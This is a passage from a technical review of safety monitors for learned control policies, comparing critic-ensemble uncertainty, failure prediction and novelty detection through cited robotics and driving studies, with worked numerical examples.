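Proponents reply that value uncertainty covers everything the task rewards. A shuttle can tip over or get stuck in mud without colliding with anything, and a network that predicts only collisions would not detect either problem. Osband and colleagues add that value uncertainty depends on the features that affect reward, so a new shop sign can mislead a detector of unusual images but may not change any critic's estimate.

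Which argument is stronger depends on the reward. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for the longest plausible delay, doubt about the delay can contribute a variance of at most 0.25, while critics evenly split over whether a collision will occur have a variance of 2,500. A large variance then almost certainly concerns safety. If the two penalties are closer, the objection still applies, because a large variance may reflect only doubt about the delay. An engineer could train a second ensemble on the collision part of the reward alone, but that ensemble would be a collision predictor. Neither ensemble covers damage that the reward omits.

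### Why a fixed random component helps

Bootstrapping alone may not make critics disagree about states the agent has never visited. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has not yet received any reward. Every resample of its data then contains only zero rewards, so every critic may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in unvisited states.

They therefore add a second network to each member of the ensemble:

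Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Here fₖ is an ordinary trainable network. The *randomized prior function* pₖ is a network with random weights that never change, and β sets its scale. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the data, so on familiar states fₖ learns to cancel pₖ's contribution. In the table below, β is 1, the true value of the familiar path is 10, and for simplicity each fₖ gives the same output in both places.

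| | Path: prior + trained | Path: sum | Yard: prior + trained | Yard: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 2 + 8 | 10 | −2 + 8 | 6 |
| Critic 2 | −1 + 11 | 10 | 4 + 11 | 15 |
| Critic 3 | 3 + 7 | 10 | 1 + 7 | 8 |

The critics agree exactly on the path, but their estimates have a variance of about 15 in the yard, where the trained parts had no examples from which to learn to cancel the priors. In an ordinary ensemble, training changes the random initial weights themselves, so the initial differences between members can disappear even where there is no data. Keeping the priors fixed during training prevents this.

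Osband and colleagues prove that a version of the procedure is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise. They present this as a check that the method is sensible in a simple case. In a deep network, however, the trained parts may happen to keep cancelling their priors far from the data, and the critics would then agree without good reason.

Their experiments concern exploration. In one, an agent has to make the right choice N times in a row, each right choice carries a small penalty, and only the last one brings a reward. Random exploration takes on the order of 2ᴺ attempts. Among three kinds of bootstrapped ensemble, only the one with fixed priors solved large problems, up to N = 60, and its learning time grew roughly with N³. In a harder version of the pole-balancing task, where the pole starts out hanging down, only the ensemble with priors ever achieved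 a positive reward. Exploring agents seek out the disagreement that cautious agents avoid, so these results are indirect evidence that the priors keep critics disagreeing in unvisited states. Researchers are still working on how to design priors, for example in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026).

Osband and colleagues also identify a flaw in Monte Carlo dropout. If engineers copied a data set a hundred times and trained on all the copies, the spread of the dropout predictions would not change. A shuttle that used dropout could not distinguish one encounter with a skateboarder from a hundred identical ones. They call the copied data set a somewhat contrived example and note that a later variant, *concrete dropout*, learns its dropout rates from the data.

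### An early comparison of three estimators

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues compared concrete dropout, bootstrapping, and bootstrapping with random priors as ways to detect unfamiliar situations. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the bootstrapped versions had ten outputs that shared those layers. The detector flagged a situation as unfamiliar when the variance was more than one standard deviation above the training-data average.

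The researchers built two environments that they could alter after training. One was a 12-by-4 grid with two rooms, in which the agent had to get from a random start on the left to a random goal on the right. Each new configuration moved the range of starts one column to the right and the range of goals one column to the left. The other was LunarLander, a rocket-landing game, in which each new configuration moved the landing pad further from its usual area.

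Each detector's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar cases it flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Estimator | F1 on the grid | F1 on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete dropout | 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Bootstrapping, with or without priors | 0.67 to 0.96 | Up to 0.90 |

The version with priors had the highest LunarLander score. With the bootstrapped versions, detection generally improved as the environment changed more, and uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell. Dropout showed neither pattern. In one case, its uncertainty dropped sharply between two configurations even though the agent was doing worse.

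If familiar and unfamiliar cases are equally common, a detector that always raises an alarm has an F1 of 0.67, and the lowest bootstrapped score on the grid is no better. This is partly because of how the researchers labeled the data. They counted everything from an altered configuration as unfamiliar, but the first altered configuration shared four of its five starting columns and four of its five goal columns with training. If all columns were equally likely, 64% of its episodes began with a start and goal that could have come up in training, and a good detector should not have raised an alarm in most of those episodes. The best grid score, 0.96, came from the fifth configuration, whose column ranges no longer overlapped with those in training.

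The result is evidence against using dropout in value functions, even in the variant designed to fix its known flaw, but it may not hold for other networks. In Flögel and colleagues' experiment with a robot's policy, dropout responded more strongly to additional people than an ensemble did.

### Driving with a limit on disagreement

In two Swedish studies, disagreement among critics restricted what a simulated vehicle could do. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) trained ten critics with random priors to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer on a one-way highway with three lanes and 25 cars. Every second, the agent chose among ten combinations of acceleration and lane change. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg,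 2020) applied the method to a car that had to cross one or two streams of traffic.

Both systems measure uncertainty as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean, a ratio called the *coefficient of variation*. The agent discards every action whose ratio is above a threshold and takes the remaining action with the highest mean value. If no action remains, the truck falls back on staying in its lane and braking hard, and the car falls back on giving way, braking harder than it is normally allowed to.

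At the intersection, the ratio for chosen actions averaged about 0.04 after training, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. In the three-critic example, the ratio is 0.016 for the student and 0.42 for the rider. Because 0.42 is above the threshold, the shuttle would reject its candidate action towards the rider, but it could still take another action on which the critics agreed. Like the collision networks, the method evaluates each action separately. It needs neither a planner nor a collision label.

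On the highway, the ensemble indicated high uncertainty outside the training distribution and chose safe actions, while a standard agent with a single critic caused collisions. At the intersection, the rule removed all collisions in situations like those in training and most in others. The improvement in familiar traffic matters because some situations are rare even within the training distribution. But counting only collisions makes any agent that brakes often look good, so the counts have to be read together with how often the car reaches its goal.

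Dividing by the mean makes the threshold independent of the scale of the rewards, but the ratio becomes erratic when the mean is close to zero. At the intersection, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, so values near zero are likely. Estimates of −0.1, 0 and 0.2 give a ratio of almost 4, although they differ by at most 0.3. The scale of the priors, β, must also suit the task. The researchers set it to 50 on the highway, where rewards of up to 1 per step can add up to values near 100, and to 1 at the intersection.

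### Critics trained to disagree

Random priors leave it to chance where critics disagree. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, try to produce disagreement deliberately, just outside the range of the training data. Their method, UARL, builds on *domain randomization*, in which engineers vary the physics of a simulator during training so that the policy will cope with a range of conditions. It works as follows:

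1. Record data in the ordinary simulator. Then widen the range of one parameter, such as the robot's mass, and record a second set of data.
2. Train the policy and critics on the ordinary data, with an extra term that pushes the critics away from their targets on the altered data.
3. Compute the critics' variance on a small set of recordings from the real environment, made with a policy already known to be safe.
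4. If the variance is below a threshold, deploy the policy. Otherwise treat the altered data as ordinary, widen the range again and continue training.

The extra term for each critic is

λ exp( −(Q(s, a) − y)² / 2δ² )

The exponential term is largest when the critic hits its target y exactly, and it shrinks as the critic misses. With δ at 0.01, the paper's value, a miss of 0.01 reduces the exponential from 1 to 0.61, and a miss of 0.05 reduces it to almost zero. The term pushes each critic away from its own target, not from the other critics. Two critics with the same target could therefore both overshoot it by 0.05, which would make the term nearly zero for each, and still agree perfectly.

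UARL usually has only two critics, so the variance is a quarter of their squared difference. Danesh and colleagues tested UARL on five walking and swimming machines in the physics simulator MuJoCo, varying the starting noise, the friction or the mass. On the four-legged Ant, they widened the mass range to five and then ten times the normal mass. UARL's variance separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at every stage. EDAC, an older method with ten critics, separated them well after the first widening but rarely after the second. The evidence is a set of plotted variance curves, which are hard to compare with the AUROCs reported for PEDM or DEXTER.

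In another test, the friction under the simulated HalfCheetah jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 mid-episode. Variance rose sharply only among UARL's critics, not in three other methods that use ensembles of critics, even though those methods had trained on data from the new conditions. But UARL had trained with a friction of 0.5 as ordinary and 0.6 as altered, so 0.8 was a larger version of a change its designers had already chosen. The Ant test varied mass in the same way. If engineers varied the friction of the shuttle's path, this training might prepare its critics for wet leaves, but it would probably do little to prepare them for the rider.

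They also used UARL to decide when a policy was ready for ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot with 12 driven joints. They recorded ten runs of a safe policy on the robot. For a policy trained with body mass varied by up to 1 kilogram either way, the variance on these recordings exceeded the threshold, so the method vetoed deployment. After they widened the range to 3 kilograms and trained further, the variance fell below an updated threshold. They widened the range of friction in the same way. The robot then walked without a failure on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, for 60 seconds at a time, while carrying 3 kilograms. These runs support approving the retrained policy, but they don't show that the earlier one would have fallen.

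In simulation, variance on the target data fell over three rounds of training while the return in the target environment rose. This is encouraging, but each round also brought the training conditions closer to the target, which would change both numbers even if variance did not differ between good and bad policies within a round.

### Whether changed dynamics must raise the variance

In an appendix, Danesh and colleagues try to prove that critic variance will reliably detect a change in dynamics. Their argument fails both in claiming that a change in dynamics must alter the true values by at least a certain amount and in claiming that the variance will reveal the difference.

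Let φ stand for the physical parameters in training and φ′ for those in deployment, with a distance d between them. Q_φ and Q_φ′ are the true values of the same policy under each. T_φ is an operation that takes any value function and replaces each value by its average target, r + γQ(s′, a′), under the dynamics φ. The true values are those it leaves unchanged, so T_φ Q_φ = Q_φ. Double bars denote the largest difference over all states and actions. The appendix first establishes

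‖T_φ Q − T_φ′ Q‖ ≤ C d

where C depends on how steeply rewards, transitions and values can change. In words, a small change in the physics moves the targets by only a small amount. The triangle inequality also gives

(1 + γ) ‖Q_φ − Q_φ′‖ ≥ ‖T_φ Q_φ′ − T_φ′ Q_φ′‖

From these two results, the appendix concludes that

(1 + γ) ‖Q_φ − Q_φ′‖ ≥ C d

This does not follow. The conclusion requires the right-hand side of the second line to be at least C d, but the first line limits it to at most C d, and it may be zero. Similarly, if Anna has at least as much money as Ben, and Ben has at most 100 euros, Anna may still have nothing.

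The conclusion is also false. Suppose the shuttle's state includes the cabin temperature, its reward depends only on its driving, and a mechanic installs a stronger heater. This changes the transition function but none of the values. The first line instead supports an upper limit of C d / (1 − γ) on how much true values change, which the appendix also derives. That limit is reassuring about small changes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will detect a large one.

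The second step starts from a correct identity. If the true value in deployment is Q′, the average squared error of the critics is

(1/N) Σᵢ (Q′ − Qᵢ)² = σ² + (μ − Q′)²

A high variance therefore implies a high error. Detection requires a high error to imply a high variance, which the identity doesn't guarantee, because the second term can account for all the error. Suppose the three critics value braking at 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2, as they do for the student, and wet leaves reduce the true value of braking from 10 to 2. The second term rises from 0 to 64, but the variance stays at 0.03.

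The variance cannot respond directly to changed dynamics because each critic's estimate depends only on the state, the action and weights fixed in training, not on the next state. Changed dynamics can raise the variance only by bringing the shuttle into states, or leading it to consider actions, on which the critics already disagree. If the shuttle drove onto wet leaves at an ordinary speed, PEDM would detect the failed prediction at once, but the variance might not rise until the shuttle had slid off the path.

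UARL's extra training term does not close this gap. On altered data, the same state and action lead to a different next state and so usually to a different target. A critic that is accurate for the ordinary simulator already misses that target, so the term is almost zero even when the critics still agree. Danesh and colleagues concede that critics can agree by coincidence in conditions they were never trained on. The case for UARL therefore rests on its experiments, where the altered physics probably changed the states as well. A robot with ten times its usual mass soon moves at speeds and in postures that its critics were never trained on.

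## The case for predicting failure instead of novelty

A monitor on the campus shuttle exists to prevent accidents, and an unfamiliar situation need not lead to one. Some researchers therefore argue that the monitor should predict where the policy will fail. Their argument has three premises:

1. Interrupting the policy helps only where the policy would do worse than whatever takes over from it.
2. The policy does well in some unfamiliar situations.
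3. It does badly in some familiar ones.

If all three are true, novelty would be the wrong thing to detect. Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar situation would sometimes interrupt the policy when it was driving well and leave it in control when it was driving badly.

Familiarity and safety can combine in four ways. The table shows what a perfect novelty detector and a perfect failure predictor would do in each case.

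| Case | Familiar? | Does the policy cope? | Novelty detector | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student makes room | Yes | Yes | Silence | Silence |
| Narrow gate where the shuttle often scraped a post in training | Yes | No | Silence | Alarm |
| Path newly repaved in red brick | No | Yes | Alarm | Silence |
| Rider does not give way | No | No | Alarm | Alarm |

The two monitors give different results for the gate and the red brick. If errors are counted by familiarity, as they have been so far, the alarm on the red brick is correct. Supporters of failure prediction would call it a false alarm, and the lack of an alarm at the gate a missed failure. How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. Novelty would be a good substitute for predicted failure if almost every failure happened in an unfamiliar situation and almost every unfamiliar situation led to a failure.

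### How many errors a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the size of the mismatch for image classifiers. They define the *scope* of a classifier f as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true label. Any input outside this set is *out-of-model-scope*. The scope belongs to one particular network and changes when engineers retrain it. A test of novelty detection, in contrast, depends only on the data, so the right answers are the same whether the monitored network is excellent or useless.

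Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector. They treated a standard set of test images as familiar, added a set of unfamiliar images, and flagged every image in the second set. They did this with 27 unfamiliar sets and two networks, making 54 combinations. Some unfamiliar sets contained objects from classes the network had never learned, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and some contained adversarial images.

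When images come from new classes, every alarm the perfect detector raises is justified, because the network cannot output the correct label. In the median experiment, however, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. With altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

In their brightness example, one network labelled 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% of images at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 brightened ones, and flags exactly the brightened ones.

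| Brightness factor | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 of 259 (76%) | 804 |
| 3 | 448 of 511 (88%) | 552 |
| 4 | 621 of 684 (91%) | 379 |

At a brightness factor of 2, four out of five alarms are unnecessary. Guérin and colleagues see a further problem for novelty detection in deciding whether such mildly brightened images count as out-of-distribution, since nothing in the images determines where the boundary lies. It is much clearer whether the network labelled an image correctly.

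Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers can keep their novelty scores but should judge them by how many errors they catch. This changes which monitor looks best. In their comparison of six existing monitors, Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images, clearly caught the largest share of errors. It did not stand out when they scored the same monitors on detecting novelty.

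They also suggest fitting a monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. One of their networks got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. With such images left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but the method takes almost no extra work. For the shuttle, it would mean removing the scrapes at the gate from the data that define normal driving.

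Other researchers have adopted the same target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is in distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls novelty detection at best a rough proxy for errors, and describes a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. "Acceptably accurate" suits a steering angle better than "right" or "wrong", since an angle can be slightly off without doing harm.

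These experiments support the second and third premises but provide little evidence about the first. A classifier can leave a rejected image unlabeled, whereas a moving shuttle needs something else to take over.

### When handing over helps

Keller, Bloße and colleagues directly tested handing over, with a robot arm that could pass a task to a more capable policy. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (2026), they studied SmolVLA, a policy that receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, and outputs movements. Inside its network, SmolVLA computes an embedding of each observation, which is a list of features. They left the policy unchanged and added *kernel heads*, small models that compare the embedding of a new observation with those of the training demonstrations. The heads are external detectors, although Keller and colleagues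 describe their output as the policy's epistemic uncertainty.

The similarity of two rescaled embeddings z and z′ is

k(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ² )

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart, with ℓ setting the scale. The score of a new observation is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where Z contains the embeddings from training, K holds the similarities between them, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With only one training observation, this reduces to 1 − k² / (1 + λ). If λ is 0.001, the score is about 0.001 for a repeat of that observation, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for something completely different.

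The formula measures only how well the demonstrations cover an observation. It contains no actions, rewards or outcomes, so a low score does not mean that the policy has learned to act well there.

Keller and colleagues tested the heads on ten simulated household tasks, with 50 starting positions for each. If the policy succeeds from a given start with probability p and the supervisor with probability s, referring that start to the supervisor changes the chance of success by s − p. They referred starts in order of uncertainty, highest first, and measured the benefit on a scale where 0 is no better than random referral and 1 is as good as a ranking made in hindsight.

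Across all the tasks, the two main heads scored 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as disagreement between two separately trained policies (0.48) and a count of the demonstrations for each task (0.52). The heads' predictions mostly reflected which tasks the policy had practised. Within a task, the better head scored only 0.11. Much of the variation within a task was luck, because the same policy often succeeded on one run and failed on another from an identical start. Even a ranking based on the gain observed in one run scored only 0.27 on later runs.

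Keller and colleagues then disturbed the inputs on purpose and used a supervisor that had practised with the same kinds of disturbance. Referral helped a great deal in some cases:

| Disturbance | Policy's success | Supervisor's success |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |

Mild image noise and slightly dimmer light did no harm, so referral would have gained nothing. A moved camera hurt both policies by similar amounts. When something partly hid the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the policy it replaced. A novelty detector would correctly flag all of these changes, but referring them to the supervisor would be pointless or even harmful.

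The scores were still useful overall. Within tasks, the better head now reached 0.46, compared with 0.40 for disagreement between two policies. The disturbances that were easiest to detect also tended to reduce success the most, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But among those that this head detected almost perfectly, the drop in success ranged from under 20 percentage points to complete failure. Novelty was a fairly good guide to failure in this experiment, partly because the supervisor had trained for these disturbances. Keller and colleagues did not test failures that were new to both policies.

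The results also pose a problem for failure prediction. On black ice, both the shuttle's policy and an emergency brake might send it sliding into a wall. A perfect predictor of the policy's failure would raise an alarm, but handing over would not help. The first premise therefore requires comparing the policy with its replacement, and if handing over has drawbacks, the replacement must be enough better to outweigh them.

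### Learning when to ask an expert

YRC-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), makes this comparison part of the score. A *novice* policy has mastered its training tasks but is tested on different ones, which an expert can handle. At each step, a *coordination policy* decides whether the novice or the expert is in control. Designers must prepare the coordination policy without access to the expert or the test tasks.

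The benchmark has 19 environments:

- three MiniGrid navigation tasks, such as finding a key and opening a door, with larger grids in the test
- eleven Procgen video games, with an easy version for training and a hard one for the test
- five CLIPort tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, with new shapes and colours in the test.

Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty of αR̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a weight between 0 and 1. For example, if the expert earns 10 points in a 100-step episode, R̄ is 0.1. At α = 0.5, the penalty for leaving every step to the expert is 5 points, so the net return is 5. At α = 1, the net return is zero. The final score is the area under the curve of average return against α, so a method has to do well at many values of α.

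Danesh and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to yield. Five use the novice's logits, including the entropy and margin scores described earlier. Another uses *Deep SVDD* (deep support vector data description), a novelty detector that trains a network φ to map familiar inputs close to a fixed centre c. Its basic training objective is to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

and the distance of a new input from c is its novelty score. The training data should end up inside a small sphere, with unfamiliar inputs outside it. This is not guaranteed, because a network that sent every possible input to c would minimise the objective perfectly and detect nothing.

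Each method needs a threshold, which is hard to choose without the expert. The researchers therefore simulated the novice and expert on the training tasks, using a deliberately weakened novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert, and kept the threshold that worked best. This approach works well, since choosing the threshold under the true test conditions instead brought little improvement in most environments.

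No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. The logit scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of them, which counts against novelty detection. But logit scores do not predict failure either, since they mostly measure how strongly the novice prefers one action. Calling the expert at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, also beat the more sophisticated methods in several environments.

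Deep SVDD's weaker result should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers used the software's default settings, and the paper describes the rule in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the novice yields when an input lies far from the centre, but in the appendix it yields when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would call the expert for the most familiar inputs. The discrepancy may only be a writing error, but if the code followed the appendix, the comparison would be unfair to Deep SVDD.

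A coordination policy trained by reinforcement learning did substantially better than the simpler rules in 10 of the 19 environments. On one CLIPort packing task, its weakest version scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best of the other methods, and on the other four CLIPort tasks its lead was about 21% to 40%. The policy trained with the expert on the test tasks, so its results are an upper bound rather than a fair comparison. Still, it learned from the results of handing over, which is what should matter under the first premise.

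Danesh and colleagues conclude that a single threshold is too simple a rule. They also found that the learned policy did better in 15 environments with raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The novice's features apparently lack some of the information needed to predict when it needs help, which limits any monitor that uses only those features.

### Training a network to predict errors

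Failure predictors need examples of failure, and Chen, Yoon and Shao found a cheap way to make them in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020). Their earlier detector used an autoencoder to score a picture of the pixels that mattered most for steering. The new one uses a second network to predict the error of the steering network:

n(x) ≈ | y − p(x) |

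where p(x) is the predicted steering angle and y is the recorded one. The second network receives the picture of important pixels and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer. It can therefore learn which steering decisions normally go with which parts of the road.

For every batch of training images, Chen and colleagues also make adversarial copies by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the steering error. In one case, an invisible change moved the predicted angle from 0 to 26 degrees. The correct angle is still known because the road in the picture has not changed, so the copy adds a labelled failure to the training data without a real crash.

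Unlike the autoencoders, the new network could separate the attacked images from ordinary ones, but this test favoured the network because it had trained on the same kind of attack. A test with brightened images is more convincing because the network had not trained on any. As the brightness increased, so did both the steering error and the network's estimate of it, while the autoencoders' scores did not reflect the change.

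The new network also matched the older methods at recognising images from other driving data sets. One autoencoder trained on real roads failed to flag images of an indoor track because they were so plain that it reconstructed them more accurately than its training images.

Steering error is still an imperfect measure of danger. If a human driver passed a bench on the left and the network chose the right, the error would be large even though both routes were safe. An error of five degrees might be harmless on an open path but cause a scrape at the narrow gate. It would be better to predict whether the shuttle will collide with something, but small changes to recorded images cannot show what would have happened next.

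### Dangers the predictor has never seen

Failure prediction also faces the objection from Kahn and colleagues that a predictor may rate a completely new and dangerous place as safe. If every collision in the shuttle's training involved a post or a wall, nothing in that training links the rider with danger.

This objection does not refute any of the three premises, because failure may be the right thing to predict and still be unpredictable where nobody has seen it happen. But it does show that a failure predictor can miss dangers that are too new, the reverse of the gate case, where the danger was too familiar for a novelty detector to catch. An obvious response is to use both signals.

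Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, do this for robot arms that learn by trial and error. SEVI's *evidential safety critic* learns in much the same way as the critics described earlier, but it estimates the discounted probability of a future safety violation instead of future reward. For each state and proposed action, it outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, from which the system calculates

risk = L(m)

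uncertainty = β / ( ν(α − 1) )

where L is the logistic function. The number ν represents the strength of the evidence for m, and α and β describe how much the target varies. This gives both estimates in a single pass, without an ensemble. If either one reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over. Shithil and Liu trained this policy on recordings of people guiding the robot away from trouble.

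Suppose m is −2, α is 3 and β is 1. The risk is 0.12, whatever the value of ν. The uncertainty is 0.05 when the evidence is strong (for example, ν = 10) and 1 when it is weak (for example, ν = 0.5). On the real robot, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so a monitor that used risk alone would allow the action in both cases, while the combined monitor would interrupt it when the evidence was weak.

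Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on three tasks. Only the last, inserting a USB connector, used a real robot. Unsafe events in that task included excessive force and contact with forbidden parts of a motherboard.

| Task | Final success, risk only | Final success, both | Unsafe events in training, risk only | Unsafe events in training, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack (simulated) | 77% | 81% | 234 | 154 |
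| Moving a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 63% | 67% | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB connector (real) | 66% | 83% | 32 | 15 |

The simulated results are averages over five training runs, each followed by 20 trials. The real-robot results come from three training sessions per method, each lasting three hours and followed by 50 trials. Unsafe events on the real robot fell by half, which is a large improvement compared with the standard deviations of 4 and 5, but three sessions are very few.

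Across the three tasks, the combined monitor had 479 unsafe events, 23.5% fewer than risk alone (626) and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone (about 695). This supports predicting failure if only one signal can be used, but it is stronger evidence for using both. Nearly all of these events came from the simulated tasks, so the totals provide little evidence about which single signal is better on a real robot.

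A separate test measured how well each version recognised runs that would become unsafe, in both familiar and altered conditions. For the USB task, the alterations were distracting objects and different cable layouts.

| Unsafe runs detected | Risk only, familiar | Risk only, altered | Both, familiar | Both, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80% | 61% | 92% | 73% |
| Nut | 27% | 38% | 66% | 48% |
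| USB connector | 52% | 54% | 82% | 57% |

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the version that used only risk should have missed more dangers in altered conditions. It did on the block task, but on the other two tasks it already performed poorly in familiar conditions and got no worse. However, the changes were moderate, and the objection concerns completely new inputs.

On the real robot, adding uncertainty raised detection by 30 percentage points in familiar conditions but by only 3 in altered ones. If uncertainty signaled missing training data, the gain should have been larger in altered conditions. Even the full system missed 43% of the unsafe runs in those conditions.

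In altered conditions on the USB task, the share of safe runs that passed without an alarm rose from 64% to 91%. Adding a second trigger to the same critic, with the same risk threshold, could not have caused this, because it can only add alarms. The two versions probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in the risk threshold, so uncertainty cannot account for all of the improvement.

SEVI also needs failures to learn from. Its critic trained on recorded failures, and Shithil and Liu set its thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. A robot arm can fumble a USB connector fifty times without doing much harm, but nobody could collect fifty collisions with pedestrians to calibrate the shuttle. Its engineers would have to simulate failures, and the simulator would include a rider who does not give way only if someone had thought to add one.

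## Why each kind of signal can fail far from the training data

A monitor that has no recorded failures to learn from must rely on novelty or uncertainty. Richter and Roy chose an autoencoder because they did not trust ensembles or dropout on very unfamiliar inputs. Supporters of internal uncertainty expect it to be reliable on such inputs. *Deep Insights*, a chapter on uncertainty in dropout networks, argues that uncertainty grows further from the training data because a large network can explain that data in many ways.

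Both claims are about what a neural network outputs for inputs on which training never corrected it. Neither claim holds in general, and they fail for some of the same reasons.

### Autoencoders that copy too well

The simple autoencoder for the shuttle's two speed readings had an error of zero at (10, 10), far beyond any speed in training. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every linear autoencoder has this fault. It learns a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the data, and it rebuilds any point on it perfectly, however far the point is from the training data.

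Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but most use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Beyond the edge of the training data, moving further out may not switch any more units on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. In tests on two-dimensional data, Bouman and Heskes found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the training data. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoid this problem, but deep networks that use them are harder to train. Networks with sigmoid units also left a band of low reconstruction error between two separate clusters of normal data.

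Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. They decoded a grid of these pairs into images and looked for any that the network reconstructed well. One of these images resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. No threshold on the error could flag that image without also flagging every training image.

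They had to search for this image, so the result does not show how often a real camera would produce one like it. But ordinary images can cause the same problem. For example, Rausch and colleagues' autoencoder accepted 83% of the digits left out of its training. Whether the problem appeared depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes changed from one round of training to the next. A good result from one trained autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that another will work.

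Researchers have proposed several repairs. One adds a memory of normal patterns to the autoencoder, which limits what it can rebuild but also makes it much worse at rebuilding normal data. Another trains it to turn deliberately corrupted inputs back into normal ones. This improves benchmark results, but Bouman and Heskes note that the researchers did not measure how much of the gain came from fixing this fault. A third also checks how far an input's compressed version is from those of the training data. That would catch (10, 10), but not an input that the encoder places between two normal clusters.

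Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for inputs that an autoencoder handles badly before relying on it, using an optimiser if there are too many dimensions for a grid. This search is worth doing, but finding no such inputs does not prove that the detector is safe.

### Density models that favour plain images

A density model directly estimates how probable an input is, which seems to avoid the problem. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

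Likelihood here is in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the model gave a much higher likelihood to a kind of image it had not been trained on. Two other kinds of density model also gave the house numbers the higher likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs the lower likelihood.

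The asymmetry suggests that plainness matters. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always had the highest likelihoods and that complex ones tended to have the lowest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an equation that helps to explain this. If P is the familiar data, Q the unfamiliar data and p the model, then

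E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = D(Q‖p) − D(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side should be positive, which means that familiar data has the higher average log-likelihood. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and H is entropy, which is low when data varies little. If the unfamiliar data varies much less than the familiar data, the last two terms can make the whole sum negative.

Suppose every pixel value from the shuttle's camera has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and the model matches this distribution perfectly. Thick fog then reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. D(Q‖p) is 1.81, D(P‖p) is 0 and the entropy difference is −2.30, so the sum is about −0.49 per pixel value. If the pixel values are independent, the average log-likelihood of a foggy image with 3,072 pixel values is about 1,500 higher than that of an ordinary image. More training could not help, because the model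 already fits the training distribution perfectly.

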